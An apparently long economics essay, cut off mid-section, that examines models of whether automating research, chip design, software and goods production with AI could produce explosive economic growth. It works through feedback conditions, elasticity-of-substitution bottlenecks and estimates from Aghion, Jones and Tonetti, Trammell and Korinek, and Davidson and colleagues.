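If capital kept pace with technology, K could be replaced by A, which gives the growth equation with B = 1 − β. For β below one, technology would become infinite in finite time, a Type II explosion. Ideas are nonrival, so better technology raises the output of every worker, and some of the extra output pays for more machine researchers.

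Capital lags behind output because the economy has to build the machines before they can do research. Near the explosion, this lag halves B to (1 − β)/2, so growth takes twice as long to become infinite from a given rate. An explosion still requires β to be below one. At the value of 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues estimate for the US economy, progress slows down even if machines do all the research.

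Aghion and colleagues also consider gradual automation of research when research tasks are essential. A one-time increase in automation makes technology more advanced but, for any β above zero, doesn't change its long-run growth rate, whereas continuing automation does. If σ is 0.5 and machines take over 1% of the remaining research tasks every year, a fixed number of researchers does the work of a group growing by 2% a year. If β is 0.8, technology then grows by 2.5% a year. But the economy must also build enough machines to do the newly automated tasks. With a fixed number of researchers and β above one, it can't build them fast enough, and growth fades.

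### Partial automation of both sectors

An explosion is also possible while people still do part of the work in both sectors. Let a be the share of goods tasks that machines do and b their share of research tasks. Each task again receives a fixed share of spending, which means that σ is exactly one. The number of workers and researchers is constant, and λ is one, so researchers don't duplicate one another's work. Then

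Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

dA/dt = K^b·A^(1−β)

where constants that don't affect the result are left out. With a constant investment rate and constant depreciation, capital is roughly proportional to output. Replacing Y with K in the goods equation gives K^(1−a) proportional to A, so K is proportional to A^(1/(1−a)). Putting this into the idea equation and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(b/(1−a) − β)

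The growth rate of technology rises with its level if the exponent is positive. The economy therefore explodes if

b/(1−a) > β

The condition for explosive growth comes from tracing one round of the feedback loop between technology and capital. A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises capital by 1/(1−a) percent, and each 1% increase in capital eventually raises technology by b/β percent. If the product of these two numbers is above one, each round adds more than the last. With half the tasks automated in both sectors and β at 0.5, the product is 2 and growth is explosive. With β at 3.1, the product is only 0.32.

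The argument above is a shortcut because it assumes capital stays proportional to output, which can't happen while growth accelerates. Philip Trammell found and corrected a mistake in the published proof by Aghion and colleagues, though the condition they gave was right. Jones (2026) later posted a shorter proof, written by OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*. It replaces K with K^(1−a) and A with A^β, which removes the diminishing returns from each equation and leaves only the effect of each quantity on the other. Depreciation can delay the explosion but not prevent it, because the investment that better technology makes possible eventually outgrows any fixed rate of loss.

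The same condition can separate the work that machines already do from the work that AI takes over. Let α be capital's present share in goods production and γ its present share in research. AI takes over a fraction fY of the tasks that people now do in goods production and a fraction fA of those they do in research. The labour share in goods production falls to (1−α)(1−fY), while the machine share in research rises to γ + fA·(1−γ). The economy explodes if

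β·(1−α)·(1−fY) < γ + fA·(1−γ)

Take β = 3.1, a labour share of 0.6 in goods production, and γ = 0, so that people do all the research at first. If AI takes over all research but no goods production, the left side is 3.1 × 0.6 = 1.86 and the right side is 1, so the economy doesn't explode. The left side falls to 1 only when AI also takes over about 46% of the human tasks in goods production.

The table gives the share of human goods tasks that AI would have to take over for different amounts of research automation. The last column uses a β of 1.6, roughly what Ekerdt and Wu's adjustment for researchers' ability implies.

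| Share of research that AI takes over | Share of goods production needed, β = 3.1 | Share of goods production needed, β = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 46% | none |
| 75% | 60% | 22% |
| 50% | 73% | 48% |
| 25% | 87% | 74% |
| 10% | 95% | 90% |

With β = 1.6, automating research alone is just enough, at 0.96 against a threshold of 1. The outcome therefore depends on whether measured research productivity has fallen because problems are harder or because researchers are less able. At either value of β, if machines did only a small part of research, they would have to do nearly everything else.

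Growth also accelerates very slowly just past the threshold. Once the time needed to build capital is included, the scale exponent B near the explosion is (x − β)/(x + 1), where x = b/(1−a). Suppose that β is 3.1, AI does all the research, and technology is growing by 5% a year. With half of the human tasks in goods production automated, B is about 0.05 and technology would reach infinity after about 370 years. With three-quarters automated, B is 0.47 and it would take about 43 years.

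These figures depend heavily on σ being one, which lets plentiful machine work make up for scarce human work, though at a diminishing rate. If σ were above one, research could proceed without people, and accumulating capital could produce an explosion without any new automation. Aghion and colleagues cite this as one reason to assume σ is below one. In that case partial automation never produces an explosion, however large the automated share.

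In another model, an AI improves its own intelligence directly. Its performance at cognitive tasks can become infinite in finite time, but producing goods also takes physical tasks. When physical tasks are essential, output explodes only if greater intelligence also keeps speeding up improvements in physical work. A fixed ceiling on physical productivity would prevent the explosion.

### Why automating production has the more certain effect

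Trammell and Korinek are more confident about the effect of automating production because, when machines can replace workers throughout production, the economy can make more of everything it needs by building more machines, even if research doesn't become easier or speed up.

Fixed natural resources weaken this conclusion less than one might expect. Suppose land and other resources have a fixed 5% share in production and machines do the rest. Output then grows at g/0.05, or 20 times the growth rate of technology, compared with 1.5 times at today's capital share of about a third. With technology growing by 1.3% a year, the economy would grow by 26% a year instead of 1.9%. Growth would remain exponential, because resources don't accumulate. This assumes that the elasticity of substitution between machines and resources, σ, equals one. If resources were harder to replace, they would eventually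 limit output.

If machines can build more machines without people, consumption can grow along with capital even while people still do much of the work of making consumer goods. If people do 60% of those tasks, for example, consumption grows at 40% of the growth rate of capital. The transition can also happen without a sudden advance in AI. Suppose a robot that can do any job already exists but costs too much to use. If its cost stays the same while wages rise, building robots will eventually be cheaper than hiring people.

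Trammell and Korinek first consider automating research while goods production still depends on labour, so that output is proportional to A·L. If machines do all the research, growth then explodes only if r, the returns to research, is above one. If capital can partly replace labour in production, r has to exceed only 0.6 at today's labour share of 0.6. Both thresholds are well above the value of 0.32 for r implied by the US data.

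Below the threshold, growth still depends on population growth in the long run. If r is one-third, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from one-third of the population growth rate to one-half. With population growing by 1% a year, technology growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

The temporary effect could be much larger. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. As with any one-time increase in research effort, the faster growth would fade. With r at 0.32, a tenfold increase in research effort would leave technology about 2.1 times as advanced as it would otherwise be. Trammell and Korinek think the burst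 of research may also hasten the invention of machines that can do all production, which would make the acceleration permanent.

The estimates of r come from human researchers, and r may differ for machines. People exchange ideas slowly, through speech and writing, while a large AI system can work as one unit, so adding research effort may duplicate less work. Ajay Agrawal and colleagues point out that new ideas often combine old ones. If progress slows partly because people can't keep enough old ideas in mind at once, β may be lower for large AI models. An AI developer can also copy its best model instead of hiring less able researchers, which is why Trammell and Korinek consider r = 0.6 more relevant to machines.

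Some difficulties would remain even if machines did the research. Aghion and colleagues write that AI "may resolve a problem with the fishermen", but it wouldn't put more fish in the pond, where the fish are ideas left to discover. Trammell and Korinek add that better technology may require information that people gain only by producing and using things. If that information grows with output, even many brilliant virtual researchers would have to wait for the economy to generate it.

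The historical record of steady growth determines only the ratio of λ to β, so both might be close to zero, for instance because researchers have to do some experiments one after another. Adding researchers would then bring the growth rate closer to a fixed maximum but never past it. Automating research would produce lasting acceleration only if better technology also raised the maximum, for instance by letting machines coordinate their work better.

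Finally, faster research can reduce the reward for doing it. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues model inventions that take two stages, with machines doing one and people the other. When AI shortens its stage, new inventions displace old ones sooner, so each inventor has less time to earn a profit. Firms then invest less in the human stage, and growth can slow. The problem is incentives rather than technology, so governments could counteract it by paying for the human stage. Trammell and Korinek note that, in many models of this kind, capital is already the only input to research, and growth still doesn't explode.

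## How research sectors speed one another up

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that automating AI research alone would be enough to cause one, because millions of automated researchers could plausibly make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues expressed this claim in economic equations in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025). Davidson and colleagues published the full model in 2026 as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper.

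With a single research sector, the equations are evidence against Aschenbrenner's view. At the US economy's r of 0.32, even if machines did all the research, they would also have to take over about 46% of the human work in producing goods before growth exploded. But 0.32 is the figure for the whole economy, while Bloom and colleagues' figure for computer chips is 5. The fields that produce AI also use one another's results.

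### The loop between software and chips

Davidson and colleagues treat AI as a kind of labour, whose quantity is

Z = S·c·h

where S is the quality of the software, c is the number of chips, and h is the number of calculations each chip can do. Doubling any of the three doubles the work that AI systems can do.

Chip and software research form a technological loop. Better chips can run more AI researchers, who write better software, which gets more useful work out of every chip, including work on designing the next chips. An economic loop can operate even without new ideas, as AI systems raise output and part of the extra output buys more chips to run more AI systems.

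An example with two research sectors shows how the technological loop offsets diminishing returns. Suppose that AI does all the research on software and chips, that the number of chips is fixed, and that both fields have λ = 0.6 and β = 1, so r is 0.6 in each. Leaving out constants,

dS/dt = (S·h)^0.6

dh/dt = (S·h)^0.6

If only software improves, its growth rate is proportional to S^(−0.4). By the time software is 32 times as good, it is improving at a quarter of its original percentage rate. If chips improve at the same pace as software, h equals S and the first equation becomes

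dS/dt = S^1.2

This is the growth equation with B = 0.2. By the time software is 32 times as good, its growth rate has doubled. Progress in each field gets harder as quickly as before, but software researchers now have better chips as well as better software. Progress in chips also doesn't use up any of the easy improvements in software.

Counting doublings gives the same result. One doubling of AI labour yields 0.6 doublings of software quality and 0.6 doublings of chip quality. AI labour is the product of the two, so it doubles another 1.2 times. Because the returns of the two fields add up, the fields can accelerate together even if each would slow down alone.

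For larger networks, Davidson and colleagues arrange the exponents in a matrix, with a row for each thing that improves and a column for each thing it depends on. The matrix's largest eigenvalue measures how strongly the whole set of links reinforces itself, and growth is explosive if it is greater than one. In the example, all four entries are 0.6 and the largest eigenvalue is 1.2.

### The condition for the whole economy

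The full model has four sectors in which AI can take over work from people: the production of goods and services, research on software, research on chips, and research on all other technology. Growth is explosive if

fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1

As before, each f is the share of human tasks that AI takes over in a sector, and 1−α is labour's share of production, here 0.6. Each r is the sector's returns to research.

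The sum is the number of doublings of AI labour that one doubling eventually brings about:

- **Goods and services, fY.** More AI labour raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again. After capital has caught up, output has doubled fY times, and the number of chips the economy can buy has risen with it.
- **Software, fS·rS.** A doubling of AI labour raises research effort by fS doublings, and each of those improves software by rS doublings.
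- **Chips, fH·rH.** The same reasoning applies to the number of calculations per chip.
- **Other technology, fA·rA/(1−α).** Research raises productivity in the rest of the economy. Dividing by labour's share adds the effect of the extra capital that higher output pays for.

Without the software and chip terms, this is the condition for a single research sector where people do all the research at first. The table uses rS = 1, rH = 5 and rA = 0.32. The estimates for chips and the wider economy come from Bloom and colleagues, but the value for software is disputed.

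| Sector | Returns to research | Weight in the sum | Contribution if AI takes over 13.3% of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | – | 1 | 0.13 |
| Software research | 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Chip research | 5 | 5 | 0.66 |
| Other research | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

In this model, an explosion requires AI to take over about 13% of the work everywhere, 17% of the research in both software and chips, or 20% of chip research alone. If AI did all software research and nothing else, the sum would be exactly one, which gives steady exponential growth. Aschenbrenner's claim therefore narrowly fails, though a little automation anywhere else would be enough for an explosion.

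To see how 13% can be enough, suppose AI labour doubles. AI does 13.3% of the tasks in each sector, so effective labour in each rises by 9.6%. Software then improves by 9.6%, and chips, which have returns of 5, improve by 58%. Output eventually rises by 15%, partly because other technology improves. Together, these gains double AI labour again (1.096 × 1.58 × 1.15 ≈ 2). If AI did a slightly higher share of the tasks, AI labour would more than double.

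Chip research supplies two-thirds of the total. If AI did no chip research, it would have to take over 39% of the work in each of the other three sectors.

Automation has little effect on growth at first and a very large one near the threshold. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues estimate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and that automating another five percentage points would make growth explosive. At 8%, the sum is 0.6, so an initial improvement produces a second one 0.6 times as large, a third 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the first. The total rises to 10 times the first when the sum is 0.9, and it grows without limit when the sum is one.

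All these thresholds assume an elasticity of substitution of one. Under that assumption, with 13.3% of tasks automated, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises effective labour 2.5-fold, even though the same people still do the other 87% of tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks from tasks only people can do don't overturn the result if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

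### How soon the explosion would come

The condition determines whether an economy's growth eventually explodes, but not when. To estimate the timing, Davidson and colleagues simulate the model with starting values taken from recent trends in AI.

| What AI takes over | Sum in the condition | Approximate time to explosion |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.33 | 6 years |
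| 20% of every sector | 1.51 | 9 years |
| 15% of every sector | 1.13 | 16 years |

The case with full software automation explodes first, although its sum is lower than that of the 20% case. This is probably because full automation gives the biggest boost to software, which is already improving much faster than anything else in the economy.

These times depend heavily on the starting values. Software starts out improving at 110% a year, which amounts to tripling every year if the growth compounds continuously. The column by Davidson and colleagues cites a matching estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. Other estimates for recent years range from about 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on which improvements researchers count and how large the models are.

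The simulation also assumes that an investment boom is already under way, with investment rates of 41% and 25% of output. Either rate alone exceeds total investment in the United States, which is usually about a fifth of output. Spending on AI chips has grown very fast, and the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022, but an economy investing at the simulated rates would first have to consume much less. A second calibration by Davidson and colleagues, with slower initial growth, takes longer to explode. The six-year figure therefore estimates how long the explosion would take if automation arrived in the middle of a boom much larger than today's.

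Davidson and colleagues also warn that an explosion just past the threshold may take many decades, and they present their result as a possibility rather than a forecast.

### How much depends on chips and software

The estimate of rH comes from one historical series, the growth in transistors per chip since 1971. rH is by far the highest return in the model and has the most influence on the result, so the thresholds are worth recalculating with lower values of rH. The other numbers in this table are unchanged.

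| Returns to chip research, rH | Share needed in every sector | Share needed in software and chip research only | Sum with all software research and 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 17% | 1.33 |
| 2.5 | 20% | 29% | 1.20 |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 1.13 |
| 0.32 | 35% | 76% | 1.09 |

If chips were no easier to improve than technology in the rest of the economy, the threshold for uniform automation would rise from 13% to 35%, which is still far from full automation. Davidson and colleagues found no sign that returns in the chip industry had been falling over time. But returns could still fall over the many further doublings that an explosion would need, and transistors per chip are only a proxy for useful calculations.

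The six-year scenario is much less sensitive to chips, because full software automation already brings the sum to one. It is more sensitive to rS. With 5% automation elsewhere contributing 0.33, software has to supply the other 0.67, so an rS of 0.6 would turn the explosion into a slowdown. In their 2025 talk, Davidson and colleagues used estimates of 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software. Both are above 0.67, but the lower one only by a fairly narrow margin.

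All of these figures also measure returns to human research. AI might get higher returns because it duplicates less work, or lower returns if it is good mainly at the kind of improvement that runs out soon. In either case, the historical figures would stop applying when AI took over the work, but the model uses them for that period.

Davidson and colleagues list other omissions from their model, some of which could bring an explosion closer and others delay it. The automated shares in the model don't respond to progress, whereas firms would presumably hand more tasks to AI as it became cheaper and better, which would bring an explosion closer. Firms could also move AI labour to wherever it earns the highest return. This would change the speed of growth but not the threshold for an explosion, which doesn't depend on how much labour each sector receives. The model also leaves out the costs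 of expanding quickly and the time needed to build. A chip factory that takes years to finish delays both the technological loop and the economic one.

They also ask why automating agriculture wasn't enough to meet the condition for hyperbolic growth, since tractors produced more food, which fed more people, some of whom designed better tractors. One of their answers is that perhaps it was enough, since an economy can satisfy the condition long before growth becomes dramatic. This is a weak defence because it is hard to refute. A better answer is that diminishing returns are much weaker in software and chips than elsewhere. The farming loop also depended on more births, and it weakened once richer families had fewer children. Chip production has no equivalent slowdown, as long as someone keeps paying for the chips.

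### Delays and the infinite date

In the model, an improvement in software or chips raises research effort immediately. In reality, researchers benefit only after someone has trained a new AI model or manufactured a new chip. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) examines a single research sector in which AI labour depends on the level of technology a fixed time earlier, while the difficulty of research depends on the current level. It proves that any fixed delay, however short, prevents a finite-time explosion, even if r is above one.

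Growth is still faster than exponential. Once technology is well advanced, its logarithm is multiplied by r during each delay. With r = 1.5 and a delay of six months, a millionfold improvement would become roughly a billionfold improvement six months later, and some 30 trillionfold six months after that. This growth is double-exponential, so technology never becomes infinite at a finite date. The proof that it stays finite depends on where the delay enters the equation, and it doesn't extend to a system with a second feedback channel that has no delay.

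*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, focuses on how long each round of feedback takes, which Forethought calls the generation time. Some rounds are very short, but they cover only a small part of what makes AI research better, and would probably run out of improvements if nothing else changed. At the start, people do the research and growth is exponential. As AI takes over, the generation time shrinks from human speed towards machine speed, and the growth rate climbs. When the generation time can't shrink any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, until technology approaches an absolute limit. Forethought concludes that this makes growth towards infinity at a finite date somewhat less likely.

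If the argument applies to the network, the simulated dates would mark roughly when growth became too fast for the equations to describe. Growth could still accelerate as soon as the simulations suggest, but the end of the acceleration would depend on the slowest step in whichever loop contributed most to it. For chips, that step is likely to be manufacturing rather than design.

### Measuring the loops

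Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build on the network model and try to measure part of it. Halperin co-wrote both papers, so the second is more a continuation than an independent test. It distinguishes three channels whose strengths add up: AI improving its own algorithms, output paying for the computing power and data that train better models, and output paying for the computing power that researchers use. It estimates only the first, because the other two work more slowly.

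One estimate of the feedback loop between AI capabilities and AI research measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers. The first, the returns to research, is about one, since algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the index, which is about 0.065 points. The third is how much one additional point on the index raises research productivity. For the loop to sustain itself, that increase must be at least 15% (1% divided by 0.065).

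The evidence for the third number is rough. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after Anthropic's models had gained 16 points. That is 9% per point, which puts the strength of the loop at about 0.6, below the 1 needed for AI progress to accelerate by its own power. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the return per point has been rising. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by its own power but may do so soon.

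A shortfall in the algorithm loop doesn't rule out an explosion in the network, because other sectors can make up the difference. If both sets of numbers were right, AI would need to take over only about 7% of the work in chip research, other research and production to raise a sum of 0.56 to one. The economic part of this automation is hard to see in the data so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three.

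The economic loop can also run inside a single company, with revenue in place of national output. Better models bring in more customers, whose payments buy more chips. Revenue at the leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year, but investors have provided most of the money for research. This funding currently depends on investors' expectations, so that part of the loop would weaken if they lost confidence before revenue caught up.

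Cunningham and colleagues also question whether AI ability is a single quantity that flows equally into every sector, as Z does in the network model. AI systems may improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and more slowly at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. Algorithmic progress could then accelerate for some time with little acceleration in output. The links from better software to chip design and to production would be weaker than the model assumes, so the sum in the condition would be smaller, even if machines did the same share of software research.

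## How tasks that resist automation hold growth back

Davidson and colleagues' thresholds, such as 13% automation in every sector, assume that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is one. Economists almost always estimate σ between machines and workers to be below one, in which case the tasks that only people can do cap output. Whether growth can still explode depends on how far σ is below one and how quickly machines take over the remaining human tasks.

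### Why cheap output matters less and less

Economists usually combine tasks into total output like this:

Y = (α1·Y1^ρ + α2·Y2^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y1, Y2 and so on are the amounts of each task, and the weights α add up to one. When σ is below one, ρ is negative. An infinite amount raised to a negative power is zero, so a task that machines do without limit drops out of the sum, leaving only the other tasks.

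Suppose an economy consists of calculation and nursing, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.5. With 100 units of each, output is 100. If machines raise calculation tenfold while nursing stays the same, output rises to 182. However much they raise calculation, output stays below 200. If σ were 1, the tenfold rise would bring output to 316, and further increases in calculation could raise output without limit.

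The tenfold rise also makes calculation so cheap that its share of spending drops from half to 9%. Nursing, which has not changed, takes the other 91%. The economist William Baumol described this "cost disease" in the 1960s. A string quartet needs the same four players for the same number of minutes as in Beethoven's day, but the players must be paid enough to keep them from leaving for other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. As spending moves towards activities that improve slowly, the growth rate of the whole economy falls towards theirs.

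Computers have followed the same pattern. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0% (Jones and Tonetti, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, 2026). Charles Jones uses radiologists as an example of workers whose jobs include tasks that resist automation. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that we should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists, on higher pay, because reading scans is only one of the things they do.

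### The gain from doing some tasks infinitely well

The production function gives an exact answer to the question of how much richer we would be if machines did some tasks infinitely well. Each task's share of spending equals α·(Yi/Y)^ρ, where Yi is the amount of that task. Suppose that tasks with a combined share s become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. Their terms vanish from the sum, which shrinks to 1 − s of its former value. Raising that to the power 1/ρ gives

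new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of output | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work, a third of output | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of output | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At σ = 0.5, infinitely good software would make the economy about 2% richer, equal to software's share of output. The middle row assumes that half of the income now paid to labour goes to cognitive work. Automating all of that work would raise output by 19% at σ = 0.3 and by 50% at σ = 0.5. Within each row, the choice of σ affects the gain much more than most disagreements about what AI will be able to do.

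The formula in effect assumes that workers displaced by automation stop working, so the remaining two-thirds of the economy stays at its old size. If they spread out over the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the exponent would rise from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ). At σ = 0.3, the gain from automating a third of output would then be up to 78% instead of 19%. Few software engineers would be as good at nursing as current nurses, so the real figure would lie somewhere in between.

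The same mathematics implies that failures can cause large losses. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports a recent calculation by Jones and Tonetti for tasks worth 1% of output. A tenfold gain in productivity at those tasks adds less than 1% to output, while a tenfold loss immediately cuts output by 68%. These figures correspond to a σ of 0.2; at 0.5 the loss would be 8%. Even at 0.2, output would end up only about 6% lower once workers and machines moved to the failing tasks. A low σ does the most damage when workers and machines can't move, which is a reason for caution in applying the static formula to changes that take decades.

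### What automation has done since 1950

In the long run, the speed at which human tasks disappear matters at least as much as σ. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford tried to measure that speed for the United States in a paper they have revised repeatedly. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the latest version on 23 November 2026, but the figures below come from the 29 March version unless another date is given.

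In their model, a firm hands a task to machines when they become cheaper than people. At the moment of switching, the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines go on improving faster than people do. The growth of TFP is therefore

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

where the baseline includes people getting better at their tasks and every source of progress that has nothing to do with automation.

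US business TFP grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital's share of income averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti calculate the baseline from labour productivity, which grew by 2.3% a year after a small adjustment for labour's share. Concentrating the same workers on fewer tasks contributed to that growth. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, this concentration adds x/(1−σ) to growth. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, it adds 2.4%, which leaves −0.1% for the baseline. Nearly all TFP growth must then have come from machines improving faster than people, by about 3.6 percentage points a year.

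The calculation relies on firms automating the tasks with high labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec that tasks people find hard, such as complex mathematics, are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

The weakest number is x, because no statistical office records which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list, for each industry, 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed in 1950. They then asked it to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade, and averaged the answers. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in US business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The March version has no margins of error, which would require repeating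 the exercise many times. The published instructions for the car industry even mention "the fraction of farms" that had automated a task, apparently a leftover from the instructions for agriculture.

Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but firms had used them only for tasks already automated in 1950. Business TFP growth since then would have been at least 87% lower. As the output of those tasks became cheaper, people would have spent less and less of their income on it, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero instead of rising to 42%. Further improvements in machines would therefore have affected only a tiny share of the economy. For the industries where they stop automation in 1987, the loss is 20% of TFP growth in computer manufacturing and between 50% and 57% in cars, retail and software.

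The 87% is a lower bound given the inputs, but it is sensitive to them. It falls to 57% at σ = 0.1 and rises to 134% at σ = 0.5, meaning that productivity would have fallen. The figure is even more sensitive to ChatGPT's ratings. If automation had proceeded at half the estimated pace, machines would have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, and stopping automation in 1950 would have barely reduced productivity growth. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a February talk, gives automation's contribution as "around half". The direction of the finding is plausible, since we wouldn't expect an economy with 1950's division of labour to have grown as ours did, but the percentage is much less reliable.

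### Two forecasts

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 3. Output funds research, and new ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, which makes it worthwhile to automate more tasks.

One forecast continues the pattern of US business since 1950, in which machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The other assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, where the gap was 9.5 points. Jones presented revised growth rates in May 2026.

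| Forecast | Year | Growth per year, March 2026 | Growth per year, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past pattern continues | 2075 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Machines everywhere improve like computers | 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Machines everywhere improve like computers | 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |

If the past pattern continues, people in 2060 are only 13% richer than they would be with constant growth. In the March version of the faster forecast, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. That simulation assumes a break with the past in 2020, when growth starts at 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate. The break did not happen then. If it happens later, the simulation implies that income becomes infinite about 40 years afterward.

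Long-run growth depends on whether the last few tasks are automated. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines end up doing everything, growth explodes even in the slow forecast, though only in the next century. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline, the share of tasks people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. In the slow forecast, growth is indistinguishable across these three paths for the next 75 years.

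For the baseline case, they calculate a single number, Φ, that measures the strength of the feedback. A 1% rise in output eventually brings about a further rise of Φ percent, so growth explodes if Φ is above one. It is roughly

Φ ≈ (human improvement + x/(1−σ)) / output growth

With human improvement at 0.5%, x at 1.7%, σ at 0.3 and output growing by 3% a year, Φ is 0.95, just under one. This implies that the economy will eventually grow by 19% a year, though it takes centuries to get near that rate. In the computer forecast, Φ is about 2.

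The slow forecast is therefore very close to the threshold for an explosion. By the approximate formula, an automation rate of 1.75% a year instead of 1.7% would bring Φ to 1. A σ of 0.5 would raise Φ to 1.3, while a σ of 0.2 would lower it to about 0.88 and the long-run growth rate to 7%. ChatGPT's ratings aren't precise enough to distinguish 1.7% from 1.75%, so the model's long-run results are close to arbitrary. The useful result is how slowly growth picks up in the next few decades. Even with Φ at 2, the simple formula for hyperbolic growth puts the explosion 23 years away, and the simulation takes almost twice as long because people still do the remaining tasks.

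### Bottlenecks inside research

Research also consists of tasks, and some may resist automation. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but, as Jones observes, people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Benjamin Jones, an economist who wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* with Aghion and Charles Jones, examines this problem in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). Like Charles Jones and Tonetti, he works from each kind of task's share of costs, but he applies this approach to the production of ideas. He concludes that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when it automates research and development.

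The formula for output gives the size of the limit. If AI does a fraction f of research tasks infinitely well, all tasks initially cost the same, and the researchers it replaces move to the remaining tasks, effective research effort rises by a factor of (1/(1−f))^(1/(1−σ)). The table also gives the eventual effect on technology if r, the returns to research, is 0.32, as in the US economy.

| Share of research tasks automated | Research effort, σ = 0.3 | Technology, σ = 0.3 | Research effort, σ = 0.5 | Technology, σ = 0.5 |
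|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 times | 1.4 times | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 27 times | 2.9 times | 100 times | 4.4 times |
| 99% | 720 times | 8 times | 10,000 times | 19 times |

Each of these gains is finite and happens only once, even with AI doing its part of the work infinitely well, but the gains are not small. With 90% of research automated and σ at 0.3, technology would end up 2.9 times as advanced as it would otherwise be, which is about 80 years of progress at 1.3% a year. If the automation happened all at once, technology would be roughly twice its trend level after ten years, so an economy could grow faster in that decade than in any before it despite severe bottlenecks in research.

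Much of this gain comes from researchers moving to the tasks that remain. If they could not do those tasks, because the work required rare judgement or a laboratory that was already full, automating 90% of research at σ = 0.3 would multiply research effort by 2.7 instead of 27. The mobility of scientists is therefore almost as important as σ, but it gets far less attention.

### How fast the human tasks would have to shrink

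The ceiling rises whenever AI takes over another task, which is why Davidson and colleagues find that fast enough automation can still produce an explosion. The same formula gives the required speed. If a fixed number of people, L, do a fraction 1 − f of the tasks, the amount of work they can support is proportional to L/(1−f)^(1/(1−σ)). For that amount to rise tenfold along with machine labour per person, 1 − f has to fall by a factor of 10^(1−σ). The share of tasks left to people must then shrink by a factor of about 3.2 at σ = 0.5, 5 at σ = 0.3 and 6.3 at σ = 0.2.

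The American economy has roughly managed this so far. Since capital's share of income has not changed dramatically, the effective work of machines has grown about as fast as output. At 2.3% a year, output per worker rises tenfold in a century. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, those tasks would shrink by a factor of 5.5 over the same century. With σ = 0.3, a tenfold rise in output per worker requires them to shrink by a factor of 5.

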